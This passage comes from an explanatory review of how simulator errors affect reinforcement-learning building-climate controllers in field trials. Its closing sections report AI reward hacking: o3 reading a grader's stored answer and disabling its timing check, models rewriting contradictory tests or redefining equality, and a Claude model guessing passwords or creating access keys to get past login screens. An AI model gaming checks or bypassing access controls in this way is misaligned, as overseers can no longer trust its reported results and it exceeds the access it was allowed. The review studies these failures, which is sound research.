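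Most of that saving came from the battery, the component the simulator was known to get wrong. At the end of the expensive period, the battery was less than a fifth full under the agent and half full under the rules. One likely reason is that the rules stopped discharging it at 7 pm, two hours before the price fell. A longer discharge period under the rules might have recovered some of the difference without any learning.

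A preheating mode, a common default, also handicapped the baseline by overriding its cell's setpoints on cool mornings. In the test with three price levels, the baseline heated its cell every morning and the agent never did. Some of the 39.6 percent probably comes from the baseline heating a room in the morning that needed cooling by the afternoon.

That test also had an odd result that had little to do with the simulator. The agent was meant to shift consumption out of the peak period from 4 to 9 pm, yet it drew an average of 334 watts from the grid in those hours, almost twice the 170 watts under the rules. It cut back on cooling in the early afternoon and then had to cool the room during the peak. Touzani and colleagues blame the prices and the weights in the reward. The price difference supports this explanation, since a kilowatt-hour cost only 3 cents more at the peak than in the early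 afternoon, compared with 1.20 dollars more in the high-price test. The agent lowered the total bill, as its reward required, and an agent trained in a perfect simulator would probably have done the same.

The team also ran the high-price test for a day with a larger penalty on discomfort. Discomfort fell from 3.68 to 1.88 degree-hours, and the daily cost rose from 2.46 to 2.65 dollars. One day is weak evidence, but the change is in the expected direction.

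### Two agents and one fan

When researchers compare two agents in one environment, rather than one agent in two environments as a replay does, luck in training becomes a serious alternative to simulator error as an explanation for any difference in behavior. The fan experiment by Prakash and colleagues is the clearest example.

The training data of the two agents differed only in the supply fan's power, a small part of the building's load, so the team had expected them to behave alike. Both received live readings from FLEXLAB while a separate controller ran the equipment, an arrangement called shadow mode. These were the average differences between setpoints, together with those from two related comparisons:

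| What differed | Supply air temperature | Air flow | Battery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan data in training | 3.87 °C | 0.082 kg/s | 189 W |
| Random seed in training | 4.28 °C | 0.060 kg/s | 163 W |
| Real or ideal battery in operation | 0.72 °C | 0.005 kg/s | 170 W |

The seed affected the supply air temperature more than the fan data did. Using the same seed for both agents would not remove the effect of chance, because changing the fan's power changes the rewards, which leads the two training runs to try different actions. After a few thousand steps, the runs may have little in common.

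A rough calculation shows how much this can hide. Suppose that different seeds scatter the setpoint at any given moment in a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. If the fan data also shifts every agent's setpoint by $\delta$, the average gap between an agent with good data and one with bad data is

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-\delta^2/4s^2}+\delta\left[1-2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)\right]$$

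where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no shift, the gap is $1.13s$, so the measured 4.28 °C implies that $s$ is about 3.8 °C. A genuine shift of 2 °C would raise the average gap only to about 4.6 °C. Nobody could detect that with one pair of agents.

Comparing averages over several agents would work better. With $n$ agents for each version of the data, the standard error of the difference is $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For eight agents each, that is 1.9 °C, about as large as the effect in the example. Reducing it to 1 °C would take 29 agents each, and Touzani and colleagues needed about three days to train one.

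The fan experiment does not show that the fan error changed the supply air temperature. The evidence for an effect on air flow is slightly stronger, because the fan data made a larger difference there than the seed did. The agent with the uncalibrated data also seems to have kept the flow at its minimum all day, which would be a reasonable response to data that overstated the fan's power. This link between error and behaviour is specific enough to be worth testing with more seeds.

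Touzani and colleagues found the same variability when they trained eight agents for each test with identical settings and different seeds. In each of the two tests with varying prices, only four of the eight reached a realistic solution. In the constant-price test, simulated consumption differed by about 400 kilowatt-hours between the best and worst agents. The team deployed the agent with the highest simulated reward. This is sensible when most of the variation in reward reflects real differences in performance, but it also favours any agent that benefits from an error in the simulator.

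### A battery that missed its setpoints

The battery comparison avoids the seed problem because Prakash and colleagues used the same agent with the real battery and with the ideal model. The day's energy bill was more than twice as high with the real battery. Battery management was the only visible reason, since the air temperature and flow setpoints hardly differed.

The comparison shows that an agent trained on a simulated battery that follows commands exactly can earn much less from a real one, but not how much money a better simulator would have saved. An ideal battery is more useful than a real one under any controller, so some of the extra cost would have remained even after training with a realistic model. Measuring the saving would require an agent trained on such a model and tested on the real battery. The project had no such model because the battery's response was so hard to describe.

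Here again, the policy was fitted to simulated equipment that differs from the real equipment. This cause is reasonably well established, though the size of the loss isn't. The high-price test could succeed despite the same flaw partly because it compared the controller with fairly crude rules, which an imperfectly managed battery can still beat.

### Warm water on a hot day

*Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* (Guo, Ham and colleagues, 2025) reports another test at FLEXLAB, run between August and October 2023. (The fifty-fan-speed experiment, whose first author is also named Guo, was a separate study.) The controller was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action on a fixed list and picks the action with the highest estimate. During occupied hours it had four actions, each combining an outdoor air damper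 position (20 or 100 percent open) with a chilled water temperature (6.7 or 10 °C).

Warmer water saves energy because the chiller runs more efficiently, but it also removes less heat. The supply air had to reach 12.8 °C, and water at 10 °C is only 2.8 °C colder than that.

The training simulator combined an RC model of the room with a Modelica model of the equipment. After calibration on data from July and August, it predicted room temperature with a root mean square error of 0.54 °C, and the mean errors for the chiller, pumps, fan and supply air were all below 10 percent. This was the more complete calibration of the FLEXLAB field tests because it included the chiller.

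On mild days (average outdoor temperature below 24 °C), the agent opened the damper fully and cooled the room mostly with outdoor air. It also raised the water temperature. A regression on seven days with the agent and 21 with a rule-based controller estimated the energy saving at 16.8 percent. But the rule-based controller kept the damper 20 percent open all day, so it never used this free cooling. A conventional rule that opens the damper in cool weather might have achieved part of the saving.

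The agent failed on a hot day. In the morning it again chose outdoor air and the warmer water. By about noon, the damper was back at its minimum, but the 10 °C water could no longer keep the room at its 22 °C setpoint. The agent could have switched to the colder water but did not, and after an hour a safety rule lowered the water temperature.

The reward does not explain this choice. Guo and colleagues penalised each degree above 22.5 °C as heavily as 2.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity in every 15-minute step. The whole system usually consumed no more than 0.25 kilowatt-hours in that time, so letting the room get a tenth of a degree too warm reduced the agent's reward as much as running the system at full power.

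Guo and colleagues offer three hypotheses. The first is that training included too little hot weather. They trained the agent on four selected days with a wide range of temperatures, but those days may have been slightly cooler than the site's hottest days, which usually come in September and October.

Another possible explanation is that the agent reached a condition that was rare or absent in the simulator. When the supply air is warmer than its setpoint, the room warms up and sends warmer air back to the cooling coil. The coil then has more heat to remove, but its water is too warm to remove it, so the room warms further. The agent would have had trouble recognising this cycle because its inputs included the room temperature but not the temperature of the supply air or the water.

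The remaining hypothesis is poor training. Training progress was unstable and repeated runs gave inconsistent results, even though the field agent had only four actions to choose from. The team's later simulations support this hypothesis. The team trained a DQN with 48 actions on July weather and tested it on August weather in the same simulator. On some hot days that agent fully opened the damper, let in hot air, and allowed the room to reach about 25 °C. This shows that this kind of algorithm can mishandle hot days even without simulator error. It does not prove that the field agent failed for the same reason, because choosing among 48 actions is harder than choosing among four.

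Running the trained agent in the simulator with the hot day's weather could have separated these explanations. If the agent kept the water at 10 °C and the simulated room stayed cool, the simulator was overstating how well warm water cools. If the simulated room overheated too, the training was at fault. If the agent switched to colder water, something in the real readings was unlike what it had seen in training. Guo and colleagues describe no such run, so the cause remains unknown. Unfamiliar conditions and poor training are both more plausible than exploitation, because the agent had chosen warm water on cooler days, when it worked, and apparently did not adjust on the hot day.

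The hot-day evidence is also thin. Only three of the 31 test days were hot, and two of them were under the agent's control.

### Failures in occupied homes

Few failures have been documented in occupied buildings, partly because few tests have been run in them. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) identifies only four earlier field studies of RL in residential buildings, totaling 43 days of testing. Two of the four used the same demonstration building in Switzerland.

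Their own controller ran for a month in a 1920s house in Indiana, in January and February 2025. It fitted a small RC model to a month of records, updated the model every night from new data, and used it to plan the heating a day ahead. The model took the place of a separate simulator, and its errors could mislead the controller in similar ways.

The model's error was 0.64 °C. Some alternative versions had smaller errors, but they appeared to underestimate the effect of heating. The team saw this by simulating an hour of full-power heating in each model and checking the temperature change. The team therefore chose a version that had a larger prediction error but modeled the effect of heating better.

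That version also had oddly fitted values. It set the temperature of the house's thermal mass at 26.25 °C, much warmer than the rooms, and its resistance to the outdoors was about half the value from a conventional fit to the same house. These two values partly compensate for each other, because the modelled house loses heat very quickly but receives a steady supply from the implausibly warm mass. During the test, the estimated effect of the sun also became negative, so sunshine cooled the modelled house.

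Occupants reported being cold on the second day. The simulator's error about sunshine is an unlikely cause, since a controller that expects sunshine to cool a house should heat more. The controller's objective is a more likely cause. The controller had derived its initial weights by imitating the old controller, and the weight on room temperature started near zero, then rose quickly on the first day. The early discomfort therefore came mainly from a badly initialised objective, not from simulator exploitation.

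Two more complaints came in mid-February, when the house was at 18 °C. The occupants had scheduled that temperature for those times, so the controller was following its instructions.

The house was nevertheless too cool on average, at 18.3 °C against a scheduled average of 19.5 °C. Part of the reason may be that the controller planned electrical power but could only send the thermostat a temperature, rounded to half a degree. The thermostat had its own sensor in another part of the house and often stopped the heat pump early. The house then received less heat than planned, and the controller learned from misleading records of what its actions had done. This error in the action response is well documented, but its share of the discomfort is unknown because the team did not test the controller with direct control of the heat pump.

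The cool rooms also account for much of the saving. The controller used 20.9 percent less energy than a constant setpoint after adjustment for outdoor temperature, but only 8.0 percent less after adjustment for indoor temperature as well.

Manjavacas and colleagues evaluated their controller in the Madrid house from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Rooms there, by contrast, often approached their upper temperature limit or exceeded it by less than a degree. The living room and kitchen have a large glass front, and the simulator did not reproduce the sun's effect well. Because the floor valves were fully closed during the warm spells, they attribute the overheating mainly to the sun and not to the controller.

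Closed valves are only partial evidence for that, because an underfloor system releases stored heat for hours. Heating in the morning can warm a room in the afternoon, after the valves have closed. A policy trained with too little simulated sunshine might store an amount of heat that suits the simulated house but is slightly more than the real one needs. To test this, the team could replay the same days in the simulator with the measured sunshine and see whether the policy heats less beforehand.

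Before the final deployment, the team found that sunshine and outdoor humidity at the house differed from the simulator's weather file. Control improved after the team changed the simulated distributions of both. This makes it more likely that simulator error contributed to the overheating, but several parts of the system changed during the project. The house also had no conventional controller for comparison, and one might have overheated the rooms more.

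### Why clear exploitation is missing from the field

None of these field tests contains a proven case of simulator exploitation, though simulation studies do. In *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026), agents trained directly in Modelica models of cooling systems quickly found and exploited any physically impossible source of free cooling. In one model, a software fault left the chillers off while the standing water heated beyond the model's valid range.

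The study exposed the free cooling by reporting two extra figures for every controller: its unmet cooling demand and the highest supply temperature. A controller that seems to cool a building for free is easy to spot in such a table. Engineers are likely to find and fix faults this large before they connect an agent to a building, which may be one reason field reports do not mention them. The missing heat in the FLEXLAB simulator was much harder to notice because the designers wanted the air handler to idle during expensive summer evenings.

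## Field tests in which a rough simulator was good enough

Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard of Columbia University directly tested how much simulator error a learned controller can tolerate. *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (Building Energy Research Laboratory, 2025) describes how they built four EnergyPlus models of one residential test house, with different insulation and air leakage. The models' heat-loss coefficients (watts lost per degree of difference between indoors and outdoors) were roughly 30 percent apart, so most of the models must have been well off the true value. Kerr and Howard trained deep Q-learning agents on these models and then ran the agents in the real house, where all of them kept the temperature within 1 °C of the setpoint.

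But the agents had learned different strategies, so they may have used different amounts of energy to provide the same comfort. When it is 5 °C outdoors, a house at 22 °C loses 13 percent more heat than one at 20 °C, yet both are within a degree of a 21 °C setpoint. A difference that large could cancel all the savings an owner might expect from a learned controller. The announcement doesn't report energy use, test length or weather. An ordinary thermostat can also hold a house within a degree of its setpoint, so the result shows only that a rough simulator can be enough to train a controller to do a thermostat's job.

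The real house also had more thermal mass than the models assumed, so it warmed and cooled more slowly. This did no harm here, because heat capacity matters little for holding a constant temperature. Kerr and Howard expect accuracy to matter more for shifting consumption to cheaper hours or cutting it when the grid is short of power. As in the evening-tariff example, an agent trained on models that cool too fast would probably buy needless heat at the peak price. It would also start heating too late after a cool night.

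Kerr and Howard also found a limit to this tolerance in simulation. For *Evaluating Reduced Order Models for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they trained agents on four RC models and tested them for a week in a detailed model of a commercial building in New York State. The target was 20 to 22 °C during occupied hours and 15 to 17 °C otherwise. The fullest RC model had separate branches for the external walls, roof, floor and internal walls. Its agent followed the occupancy pattern, but in wider temperature bands than the targets. Of the other three models, one left out the roof, another left out the roof and floor, and the third left out everything except the external walls. Agents trained on these three kept the building consistently too cold or too warm.

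Kerr and Howard blame the poor representation of thermal mass. That may not be the whole explanation, because a model without the roof may also leave out the heat that escapes through it. The agents in the test house coped with wrong values for insulation and leakage, while these agents failed when the model lacked whole parts of the building and the target changed during the day.

### One valve in a Swiss office

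In *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024) tested agents in July and August 2023 in an occupied 23-square-metre office in Dübendorf, Switzerland. Chilled water cools the office through its concrete ceiling, and every five minutes the agent decided how far to open the water valve. It had to keep the room between 22 and 24 °C during working hours with as little cooling energy as possible.

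The simulator was very simple. The team fitted four RC models to two weeks of data from the previous summer and tested them on a later week. The most elaborate model, with three heat capacities, fitted those two weeks best. On the later week, a model with two, one for the room and one for the ceiling, had a slightly smaller error (0.59 against 0.62 °C), so the team chose that one. It missed the late-afternoon temperature peaks, probably because the data did not include the heat from lights and appliances.

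The team used soft actor-critic, an RL method that also rewards the policy for varying its actions during training. The team trained thirty candidates for thirty simulated summers each and picked one based on its simulated energy use and comfort. In the simulator, the chosen agent used 15 percent less energy than the best of three rule-based controllers, and its temperature violations were 20 to 26 percent lower than theirs.

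An ideal predictive controller, with perfect forecasts for the next 24 hours, controlled the temperature about as well as the agent but used much less energy. According to the abstract, the agent used 29 percent more energy, the figure that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues quote. In the detailed results, however, the predictive controller used 29 percent less than the agent, which would mean that the agent used 41 percent more. Both controllers ran in the RC model that the agent had trained in, so simulator error contributed nothing to the gap, which came from the agent's imperfect training and the predictive controller's perfect forecasts.

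These are the results from the real office, compared with the best of the rule-based controllers:

| Dates in 2023 | Controller | Cooling power available | Temperature violations | Cooling delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–29 June | Rule-based | about 600 W | baseline | baseline |
| 1–19 July | July agent | about 600 W | 69% lower | 9% lower |
| 23 July–21 August | Retrained agent | about 750 W | 68% lower | higher |

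On average, the agents improved temperature control by 68 percent without using more energy. But the building's operators had lowered the water temperature from 19 to 18 °C after the July test, which gave the retrained agent a quarter more cooling power than the rule-based controller ever had. Extra power would have reduced violations under any controller, so the July test is the fairer comparison.

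Even that comparison rests on six days of rule-based control. The team also left out a period when the ventilation was off and all days with more than 2.5 hours of lost connection, when a default controller took over. To adjust for weather, it multiplied each day's violations and cooling by

$$\eta_d=\frac{\bar T_o}{T_{o,d}}\cdot\frac{\bar Q_{sol}}{Q_{sol,d}}$$

where $T_{o,d}$ and $Q_{sol,d}$ are the day's average outdoor temperature and sunshine, and the bars mark averages over the test periods. A day with half the usual sunshine therefore counts double. Like a percentage error in temperature, the factor also depends on the scale: if the average is 20 °C, a day at 15 °C gets 1.33 in Celsius but only 1.02 in kelvin. One cloudy day could distort a six-day baseline considerably, in either direction.

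The baseline was also easy to beat. During working hours, the rules opened the valve only after the room had passed 24 °C, when it was already too warm, and a concrete ceiling takes time to cool. In the simulator, a conventional controller that aimed for 23 °C came within about 5 percent of the agent on violations, although the agent used 23 percent less energy. The team didn't test that controller in the office. In the office, the agents improved on the rules by about three times as much as the simulator had predicted, which suggests that differences between the test periods helped them.

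The agents nevertheless worked in a real, occupied office. On 16 August, occupants opened the door to a neighbouring room that was at about 22 °C, the office cooled sharply, and the agent closed the valve. Coraci, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable approach for real-world implementation of deep reinforcement learning controllers*, later transferred a trained controller to another office in the same building and let it continue learning there. They report that it reduced energy use by 6 to 40 percent and improved temperature control by 30 to 50 percent.

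### A winter of radiant heating

Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Whole building energy model for HVAC optimal control*, used a much more detailed simulator to model a radiant heating system in an existing office building. They calibrated several of the model's outputs at once, using Bayesian calibration, which gives a probability distribution for each parameter, and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best parameter sets found so far. The trained agent reduced heating demand in the real building by 16.7 percent compared with the old rules, and the probability that there was any reduction was more than 95 percent.

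*Practical implementation and evaluation of deep reinforcement learning control* (Zhang and Lam, 2018) appears to describe the same trial. According to Silvestri and colleagues, the trial lasted three months and saved about 18 percent. Occupants could send their preferences to the agent through a smartphone app, but few did. Silvestri and colleagues list inefficient training and data handling as difficulties, but not dangerous or erratic behaviour in the building.

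This trial is good evidence that a policy trained in a calibrated simulator can work on a real heating system, but weaker evidence that a rough simulator is enough, because the team put a lot of work into calibration and still describes it as a practical difficulty.

### What made the tasks forgiving

The agents in the Columbia house and the Swiss office could use temperature readings to correct for a wrong heat loss, and they had time to do so because buildings change temperature slowly. In the RC room, where the simulator put the heat loss 30 percent too low, the temperature error is about 1 °C after five hours without heating, but only 0.1 °C after half an hour and 0.02 °C after five minutes. A controller that takes a new reading every five minutes can correct the error long before anyone feels it.

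Manjavacas and colleagues saw the same tolerance in simulations before their Madrid trial. When they made the simulated house's insulation worse, the agents kept it comfortable but used more energy. In the real house, the policy mostly held the water at around 34 °C and kept the valves in most rooms open. One strategy the team had tried in simulation fixed the water at 35 °C and controlled only the valves. The best policy for two mild spring weeks may have been almost that simple, which would leave few opportunities for a simulator error to matter.

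Having few actions also helps. The agent in the Swiss office controlled one valve, and on hot afternoons in mid-August it kept that valve almost fully open. The room temperature still rose about half a degree above its limit because the ceiling could not deliver more cooling. When full cooling is the right action, an agent can learn it from a simulator that is wrong about many things, as long as the simulator predicts that opening the valve cools the room.

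The goals also left room for error. The Columbia agents could be a degree off in either direction, and the Swiss office had a comfort range of two degrees. Neither task rewarded the agent for using energy at a particular hour. The Swiss simulator's error was about 2.5 percent of the room temperature, about the same as in FLEXLAB, where an agent with a time-varying tariff caused heating at the peak price. With similar simulator errors, the Swiss agent succeeded at its task and the FLEXLAB agent made a costly mistake.

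A controller trained in a rough simulator can still misbehave even if it gets feedback and has only a few actions to choose from. The FLEXLAB agent had a room temperature reading and only four actions, yet it kept using warm water on a hot day. Feedback can correct a simulator's error only if the policy has learned to respond to it.

### How many controllers reach a building

The often-quoted figure of 11 percent comes from Wang and Hong's survey of 77 studies of RL for building control, so it represents only eight or nine studies in real buildings. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 4 percent of 2,892 papers on MPC and RL for HVAC focused on field demonstrations. The two percentages do not show a decline, because the newer one also covers MPC.

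Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 104 peer-reviewed field papers in detail. Only 14 tested RL, in 23 tests. All of the RL teams trained their agents in a simulator first. Neural networks were the most common simulators, followed by EnergyPlus and simple RC models. Every policy in the published field record for RL in buildings therefore had to cope with some simulator error. But there are too few tests to show which kinds of simulator are reliable for which tasks.

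### Savings that shrink in better tests

Khabbazi and colleagues judge that 71 percent of the field papers used methods that may give unreliable estimates of performance. Short trials are one problem. In homes, the average cost saving, weighted by test length, was 57 percent in tests shorter than a week and 22 percent in longer ones. Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that heat stored in the building explains much of the difference. A new controller can take over a warm building and let it cool, and the cost of reheating it then counts against the next controller.

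In the RC room, this effect fades quickly as the trial gets longer. The room stores 5.6 kilowatt-hours per degree and needs about 101 kilowatt-hours a day to stay at 21 °C when it is freezing outside. If a trial ends with the room one degree cooler than it began, the stored heat it lost looks like a saving of 5.5 percent after one day, but only 0.2 percent after thirty.

Simulated baselines can also distort the measured savings. In about a quarter of the 206 field tests, researchers compared the new controller's real performance with a simulation of the old one. If the old controller would really have used 100 units and the simulator predicts 110, a new controller that also uses 100 appears to save 9 percent. So a simulator that was good enough for training can still be too rough for measuring the result. Khabbazi and colleagues note that model errors are often as large as the 10 to 20 percent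 that advanced control typically saves. They also warn that researchers tune these models by hand, under pressure to publish impressive results, and may unconsciously inflate the baseline.

Trials in part of a building have a similar bias. In commercial buildings, the average energy saving was 27 percent when the controller ran only part of the building and 13 percent when it ran the whole building, a statistically significant difference. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, explain how heat from neighbouring rooms can produce it. If a controller lets one room cool in winter, heat flows in from next door, and the neighbouring room's heating has to replace it. When energy prices are the same in both rooms and change slowly, the overestimate relative to the true saving is

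$$e=\frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ is the heat flow per degree between the two rooms and $\alpha_{10}$ the flow per degree between the controlled room and the outdoors. For a room with no outside walls, $\alpha_{10}$ is zero and the entire apparent saving is false.

Khabbazi and Kircher simulated a small building over five cold days, with the new controller in a quarter of the floor area. The cost of heating that quarter fell from 10.17 to 8.34 dollars, an apparent saving of 18 percent. But the cost of heating the rest rose by 1.21 dollars, so the true saving was 62 cents, or 1.5 percent of the building's bill.

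The Swiss trial covered only one office, so its cooling figure could miss heat that flowed into the neighbouring room. If the July agent kept the office warmer than the rule-based controller did, some heat flowed next door, where another system removed it, and the 9 percent reduction in cooling is too high. This matters less for the trial's main claim, which was about temperature.

An RL controller that beats a constant setpoint may still be a poor choice if a better conventional method is available. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* reports a test in the Indiana house, where researchers ran an RL controller and a predictive controller for a month each. The predictive controller did better once they adjusted the savings for comfort.

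### The failures that nobody reports

Khabbazi and colleagues removed the tests with these problems and those with incomplete information, which left 53. The average cost saving was 16 percent in homes and 13 percent in commercial buildings. Most of the evidence came from MPC. Energy savings ranged from −0.4 to 60.4 percent, and no test reported a higher cost.

That record is suspiciously good. In simulations by Taboga and colleagues, the median RL agent usually failed to beat a tuned conventional controller even without model error. Those results are not directly comparable with the field results, because the simulated agents faced stronger baselines and the score included comfort. But real trials add sensor faults, lost connections and simulator error, so one would expect at least a few clear losses.

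Publication bias, the tendency to publish successes more often than failures, could explain the absence of failed trials. Suppose that a controller saves nothing and that each trial measures its saving with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Half of the trials would show a positive saving by chance, and if only those were published, the controller would appear to save about 8 percent on average. Confidence intervals would help readers spot such results, but Khabbazi and colleagues found them in only 9 percent of papers. Their review also leaves out theses and technical reports, where a failed trial may be easier to publish.

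Some failures are never published as field tests. An operator may stop a bad controller after two days, before there is enough data for a paper. A team may also discover during testing that its simulator is too rough, as Ali and colleagues did with their hotel model, and never connect the resulting policy to the building. The simulators in published field trials are therefore a selected group, and their success rate is weak evidence of how a randomly chosen simulator would do.

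## Case reports of exploited training environments in robotics, games and language-model agents

Researchers rarely publish their failures, but those who work on digital evolution have collected theirs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 anecdotes, and in many of them a program got a high score through a mistake in its environment. Digital evolution generates many candidate designs, scores each one and makes altered copies of the best. RL is a different method, but it also keeps whatever scores well, so it can exploit the same kinds of error.

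### Zero force and free energy

In 1997, Robert Feldt used digital evolution to write brake-control software for aircraft landing on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. A good program stops the plane without putting much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected evolving one to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he next suspected the simulator. It stored the braking force as a number of limited size, which rolled over to zero when the force got too large. The winning programs braked so violently that the simulator sometimes recorded no force.

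Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, made of simulated cells, to move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution shrank the robots to a few cells. In one long step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator registered a collision and pushed them back up. Each push added energy that had no physical source, so the robot vibrated and drifted quickly. The strange gait revealed the flaw, and the team increased the damping at the ground, set a minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

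The scoring rule can be flawed even when the simulated physics is accurate. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump and scored them by how high their lowest block rose. Some scored almost ten times better than expected. When Krcah watched them, he found that they were tall poles with heavy heads that fell over and swung their feet into the air.

Lehman and colleagues classify scoring errors and simulator bugs separately, but one of their cases belongs in both categories. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own energy model as the score. The program placed all the atoms at a single point, which the model allowed. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Building simulators have the same overlap because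 the reward usually depends on the simulator's predicted electricity use.

These reports show that exploitation can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising cases, received 90 and published what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which evolution worked as intended.

### A robot trained with perfect motors

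In robotics, engineers can often trace a failure to a physical cause, because a robot falls within seconds and its joint sensors record what happened. *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023) compares three walking policies on a real humanoid. One was trained in a simulator whose motors delivered exactly the commanded torque. It performed worst and struggled to control the swing of the robot's legs.

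The main cause was that a spinning electric motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, so at speed it can deliver less torque than the controller commands. The second policy trained with this effect in the simulator and looked robust there, but its feet still collided on the real robot. The third policy also received the actual torque of each motor, calculated from the motor current, and walked much more stably. In the logs, commanded and measured torque differed, most noticeably at the right knee. With only three policies compared, luck in training may explain some of the difference in walking, but the measured torque gap is direct evidence that the simulated motors were wrong.

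The first policy relied on perfect motors, which make walking easier in general, but it probably did not exploit anything. The FLEXLAB agent similarly relied on a battery that always charged at the commanded rate.

Delay is the other common cause of such failures. *Sim-to-Real* (2018) measured the delay in the control loops of Minitaur, a four-legged robot, by sending a brief signal to a motor. The delay was 3 milliseconds in the motor's own control loop, but typically 15 to 19 milliseconds in the loop through the computer that ran the walking controller. Feedback in the simulator had been instantaneous, and policies trained that way often began to oscillate on the robot and then failed. If a leg swings back and forth ten times a second, 17 milliseconds is about a sixth of a cycle, so the policy corrects a position that the leg has already left.

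A more detailed simulator does not always solve this. For *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), researchers spent more than a week tuning a motor model that included the real control code and several sources of delay. A policy trained on it could not take a step without falling, probably because some delays were still wrong. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) still names motor behavior and communication delays as the main reasons policies fail to transfer.

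Delay matters far less for room temperature, as the slow valves in the Madrid house showed. But the assumption that equipment executes every command does carry over to buildings.

A bad enough failure can also leave engineers without the data they need to repair the simulator. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a simulator until its motions match those of the real robot. Digit, a humanoid robot, fell whenever the original policy tried to walk backwards, so the records contained no backward walking and the method could not reproduce the fall. Fitting the simulator to the falls would be risky, since many wrong settings also make a simulated robot fall. A building operator who switches off a bad controller after an hour leaves engineers with similarly little data.

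### Software agents and faulty tests

Exploits also occur in environments without simulated physics. Lehman and colleagues' collection includes GenProg, a program that repaired faulty software by evolution. In one experiment, each candidate's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct output stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave full marks to it and all the other candidates.

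Language-model agents now work in similar environments. They read a task in ordinary language, write code and run commands. Developers train many of them with RL on tasks that a program can grade, for example by running tests on the code. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high grade without doing the task.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes its tests of OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). One task asked for a fast program to run on a graphics processor. o3's program searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a function that the grader needed to time the program properly.

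An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and in roughly 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suspects that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because the model could see the whole scoring program, but the tasks were also harder and the agent software was different.

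Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, set a cleaner trap. They altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. A correct program then fails, so any program that passes has cheated. Some models rewrote the tests. Others changed the meaning of "equal" so that every comparison came out true. These are the cheating rates on tasks whose tests also contradicted each other:

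| Tasks and conditions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, loose instructions | 92% | over 85% |
| Short problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Larger software projects, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| The same projects, with an option to hand the task to a human | 9% | 12% |

The strict instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. That may be why they worked so well on the short problems, whereas METR found that simply telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one of its tasks. The option to call a human also gave the model an honest way to finish, but it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

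The percentages apply only to tasks that nobody could pass honestly, so they don't show how often the same models cheat in ordinary work. They are still better evidence than anecdotes, because Zhong and colleagues also counted the runs in which the models didn't cheat.

### Whether the habit spreads

A fault in a few training tasks would matter less if the model exploited it only there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives some evidence on whether exploitation stays that contained. Part of the model's training used simulated computer desktops, and a small share of these tasks opened with a login screen but gave no password. Training rewarded runs in which the model guessed common passwords, and sometimes runs in which it created new access keys to get past the screen.

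Anthropic then tested the model on desktops that had not shown this fault in training. When the model reached a login screen and had no password, it tried to guess one every time, and in about 20 percent of runs it tried something more serious. In a separate test for tricks such as searching for answer files, it cheated in about 15 percent of runs on new tasks. Anthropic concludes that the behavior spread widely.

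The tests show the same behavior on unfamiliar desktops, but they are weaker evidence that the faulty tasks caused it. Every Claude model in the test guessed passwords in 100 percent of runs, so the result cannot distinguish models that trained on many faulty tasks from models that trained on few or none. The tests lack a comparison with a model trained without the faulty tasks. Anthropic has removed about half of its desktop environments from future training until it can improve them, but it has also added training against cheating, so testing its next models will not isolate the cause either.

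It is less clear whether models that learn to cheat also behave worse in unrelated ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, studied this in 2026 by training models that learned to reward hack. In some experiments, they changed the instructions during training to see whether that would limit the unrelated misbehavior. They acknowledge that those experiments are hard to interpret, because the models rarely misbehaved and the error bars were wide.

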